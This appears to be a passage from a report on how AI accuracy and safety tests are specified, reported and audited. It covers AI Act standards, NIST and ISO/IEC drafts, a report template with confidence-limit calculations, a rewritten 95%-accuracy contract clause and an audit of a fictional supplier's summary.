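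The full specification is on sale, but the early clauses are free to preview. They describe repeating the initial model tests periodically as essential for checking that a system still performs consistently. They also define test data as separate from training data, and note that a label called "ground truth" may not match the real-world value. The contents list includes test techniques and coverage measures, but no clause headed sampling, confidence intervals or pass rules.

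Three other documents deal more directly with accuracy or output quality. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) is on sale, but the texts of ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* and CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* are not public. The descriptions here come from the official abstracts.

| Document | Status | Subject |
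|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published October 2022; ISO members are reviewing a draft replacement | Performance of systems that sort inputs into classes; the replacement adds regression (predicting numbers), clustering and recommendations |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | A working group has prepared a draft | Quality and safety of systems that turn text prompts into text, including how to interpret and document results |
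| prEN 18229-4 | Early European draft | Terms, requirements and guidance on accuracy, for any sector |

None of the abstracts mentions a target quantity, sampling plan, confidence interval, grader check, pass rule or retest. The full texts may well cover some of these.

The European draft could matter most because, if it becomes a harmonised standard for Article 15, suppliers who follow it will have the presumption of conformity. However, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to publish their first harmonised standard for the Act.

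### Voluntary guidance

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is still a draft, and the final version would also be voluntary. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

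The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements, running several trials per item and reporting uncertainty. It also recommends keeping every input, output and grader's verdict, and recording which company ran the model, because the same model can perform quite differently on different providers' servers. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding whether a score of 96%, for example, is good enough.

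The table compares the AI Act with the three documents whose requirements are at least partly public.

| | AI Act | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | NIST AI 800-2 draft | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Accuracy metric for the intended purpose | Risks and stakeholders' requirements | Ability measured and use of the result | Ability measured, scope and exclusions |
| Sampling plan | Representative test data | Coverage measures | Choice of benchmark and number of trials | Calculation of the number of items, where possible |
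| Margin of error | Not required | No clause listed | Interval or standard error | Interval or standard error |
| Grader validation | Not required | Data-quality tests can cover labels | Advice on scoring and debugging | Comparison with human judgements |
| Decision rule | Thresholds fixed before testing | No clause listed | Qualified claims | Out of scope |
| Retesting | After a substantial change | Periodic | Results tracked over time | Reruns after errors |

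A supplier who combined the law's advance thresholds, the Network's grader checks and ISO/IEC's periodic tests would have most of the parts of a sound test. Suppliers are not required to combine them, however, and someone would still have to set the numerical values.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked that the NIST draft also address evaluations for certification, because certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on the results. These readers need a decision rule more than most, and many are not technical.

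Princeton University researchers, who had also asked for repeated runs, objected that an average hides how serious the failures are. They wanted reports to include the worst outcomes and to separate harmless failures from harmful ones. In full records of agents doing simulated customer service, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, which a table of final scores would not have shown. They also argued that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks each result but is too low when the agent acts alone, so anyone reporting accuracy should state which of these uses the figure is meant to support.

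### Common numbers or a common process

Standards writers disagree about whether to prescribe numbers. According to the AI Standards Hub, one technical specification on the quality of AI systems gives no exact metrics or thresholds because they depend on the system. NIST's draft AI 200-2, published in August 2026, likewise helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)).

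No single pass mark or sample size would suit every use. Advice about medicines needs a much lower failure limit than advice about delivery dates, and a lower limit takes more trials to confirm.

But a standard that prescribes a process without numbers lets suppliers choose the conventions that suit them. If an assistant fails 40 of 1,000 trials, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence and above 5% at 95%. A rule that only requires suppliers to "report uncertainty" would allow either calculation, so two suppliers with identical results could reach different conclusions about whether they meet a 5% limit.

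Most of this disagreement goes away if a general standard sets the testing conventions and each field sets its own limits. The general standard could specify the confidence level, the interval method, the treatment of missing results and the number of attempts. Pharmacists or banks could then decide how many failures are acceptable. In biometrics, the FIDO Alliance already does something similar by setting numerical limits for one kind of product. If suppliers choose both the conventions and the limits, their certificates can't be compared.

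### A minimum test report

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures described how closely the test items were related. Kaur calls the review preliminary, but these are basic omissions, because a reader cannot calculate a margin of error without the counts.

Kaur proposes a 22-field reporting template, to be filled in once for each model and type of harm. The version below is shorter, also suits ordinary accuracy tests, and adds fields for the grader, the decision rule and an expiry date.

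| Field | What to report | How hard it is to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Target quantity and target population | Easy, if settled before the test |
| System | Version, hidden instructions, tools, settings and provider | Easy for the supplier; an outsider may not know |
| Items | Source, method of selection, number and exclusions | Easy; the effect of exclusions may be unknown |
| Trials | What counts as one trial, and trials per item | Easy |
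| Counts | Failures and trials in the same unit, with refusals and timeouts shown separately | Easy |
| Related items | Families of items, and the correlation within them or an upper bound on it | Hard, especially with few failures |
| Grader | Type, instructions, error rates, and raw and corrected scores | Takes human labels |
| Margin of error | Method, confidence level, and whether the limit is one-sided | Easy |
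| Decision | Rule, date it was fixed, outcome and all earlier attempts | Easy, if registered in advance |
| Search for failures | Success rate on models known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones | Very hard |
| Match with use | Known differences between test items and real inputs | Hard without access to real inputs |
| Expiry | Date, and the changes that require a new test | Easy |

Suppliers could put item-by-item results in an appendix. NIST is drafting templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, and accepted comments on the templates until 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

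Kaur writes that developers already have all the data the template needs. That seems too optimistic for the success rates of a search for failures, which Kaur calls difficult to estimate in a list of limitations. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure than the rate against unsafe ones, because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable.

An upper bound on a search's success rate against acceptable models can be used in place of the exact rate. For example, if a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and at most 30% of acceptable ones, it finds nothing in 10% of unsafe models and at least 70% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is therefore at least seven times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one.

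A test that finds no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation between related items, because when every result is the same, there is no way to tell whether failures would occur together. The tester has to take the correlation from earlier tests or assume an upper bound.

Suppose a test of 520 items in 52 families of ten finds no failures, and earlier tests suggest a correlation of 0.1. Kaur recommends reporting two upper limits on the failure rate. The first treats the items as independent and gives 0.57%. The second comes from a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from family to family, and gives about 0.82%. A common shortcut puts the effective sample size of 274 into the formula for independent items and gets 1.1%. Kaur advises against this because the formula is meant for whole numbers of independent trials, and here it overstates the limit.

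### Matching the claim to the number of trials

The template also has a field for the strongest claim the test supports. Kaur calculates how many independent trials different claims need when a test has no failures. The odds compare a given failure rate with half that rate.

| Claim | Failure rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result favours half the rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
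| A system with this rate would show no failures less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The result favours half the rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The result favours half the rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A developer whose model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench can make the first three claims about a rate of 1%, but none of them about a rate of 0.1%. Where the developer can make none of these claims, the report should give only the upper limit of 0.57%.

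The odds a developer needs depend on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much damage as delaying a safe one, and the model seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. The test then has to raise the odds that the model is safe to at least 100 to 1. With weaker evidence, releasing the model would do more expected damage than delaying it. The damage ratio and the starting odds are judgements, so the report should explain who made them.

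### Rewriting a weak clause

"The system shall be 95% accurate" leaves out almost everything a tester needs. A version for the shop's assistant might read:

1. **Claim.** The supplier shall show that the assistant answers at least 95% of customer requests correctly.
2. **Population.** The claim covers all first messages that customers sent in the 12 months before the test, in every language and including repeats.
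3. **Sample.** After the supplier has fixed the version, an independent tester shall draw 1,000 of these messages at random. The supplier shall not see them before the test.
4. **Trial.** The assistant shall answer each message once, with the settings and tools that customers will get.
5. **Correct answer.** An answer is correct if it agrees with the shop's written policy and the customer's order record. Refusals, timeouts and system errors count as failures.
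6. **Grading.** Two trained people shall mark each answer separately, and a third shall settle disagreements. They shall also mark 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers with known labels, mixed in with the rest, and the tester shall report their error rates.
7. **Decision.** With 38 or fewer failures, the assistant passes. With 63 or more, it fails. Any other result is inconclusive and does not earn a certificate.
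8. **Attempts.** The tester shall register the test before it starts. The supplier gets one attempt for each release, and the report shall list all earlier attempts.
9. **Expiry.** The result expires after six months, or as soon as the supplier changes the model, hidden instructions or tools.

The limit of 38 failures comes from requiring 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. An assistant that is exactly 95% accurate has about a 4% chance of passing. The chance rises to 41% at 96% accuracy and 94% at 97%. A supplier would therefore want an assistant that is at least 97% accurate before paying for the test. To allow two attempts with the same overall protection, the shop would have to lower the limit to 36 failures in each.

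Small grading errors could make this test unreliable. If the graders wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers, an assistant with 97% accuracy would appear to get almost 4% of answers wrong, and its chance of passing would drop from 94% to about 43%. The 200 answers with known labels would reveal a high error rate but are too few to measure a 1% rate precisely. The shop could have a senior member of staff review every rejected answer before the final count, as long as the same person also reviewed a random sample of the accepted answers.

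The clause is much longer than the original sentence, but most of it would be the same for other products. A general standard could contain the rules on grading, attempts and missing results, so a contract would only need to specify the population, the definition of a correct answer and the limit.

### Auditing a short report

A fictional supplier sends the shop this summary:

> We tested our assistant on 2,000 customer questions. It answered 1,940 correctly, an accuracy of 97% (95% confidence interval: 96.2% to 97.7%). The assistant meets the 95% accuracy requirement and is safe for all customers.

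According to an appendix, the supplier's staff wrote 210 questions in English and a language model produced ten versions of each. The supplier left out 100 of the 2,100 results because the assistant refused to answer or timed out. Another language model graded the rest. The arithmetic in the summary is correct, but an auditor should ask five questions about the summary.

**What did the supplier sample?** Staff wrote the 2,000 "customer questions", so they are not a sample of what customers ask. Staff may have written more clearly than customers do, or avoided subjects that the assistant handles badly.

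The test report counted ten versions of each question as ten independent items. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the 2,000 results carry about as much information as 364 independent ones. The interval then runs from 94.7% to 98.3%, so it no longer rules out an accuracy below 95%. The auditor should ask for the results by original question and calculate the interval from those.

**How did it grade the answers?** The supplier gives no error rates for the grader. If the grader accepted every correct answer and also 40% of the incorrect ones, only 1,900 of the 2,000 answers were correct, which would lower the accuracy to 95% before any other correction. People could estimate the grader's error rates by marking a random sample of accepted and rejected answers.

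**What did it exclude?** The supplier left out 100 refusals and timeouts. These count as failures because a customer who gets no answer has not been helped. Including them lowers the accuracy to 1,940 out of 2,100, or 92.4%. Correcting for the grading errors in the previous example as well would lower it to 90.5%. The supplier also tested no other languages, although some of the shop's customers write in Polish.

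**What did it conclude?** The test measured whether answers were correct, so it does not support the claim that the assistant is safe. It would count an out-of-date delivery time and advice to mix two cleaning products equally, as one wrong answer each. To support a safety claim, the supplier would need to define dangerous answers, count them separately and report an upper limit on how often they occur. The test also does not support the claim about "all customers", because it covered only questions in English.

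The supplier could fix the summary without running another test:

> Our staff wrote 210 questions in English, and a language model produced ten versions of each. An automatic grader, which we have not checked against human judgements, accepted 1,940 of the 2,100 results. The assistant refused or timed out in 100 cases, and the grader rejected the other 60 answers. We have not tested whether the assistant meets the 95% requirement for real customer requests.
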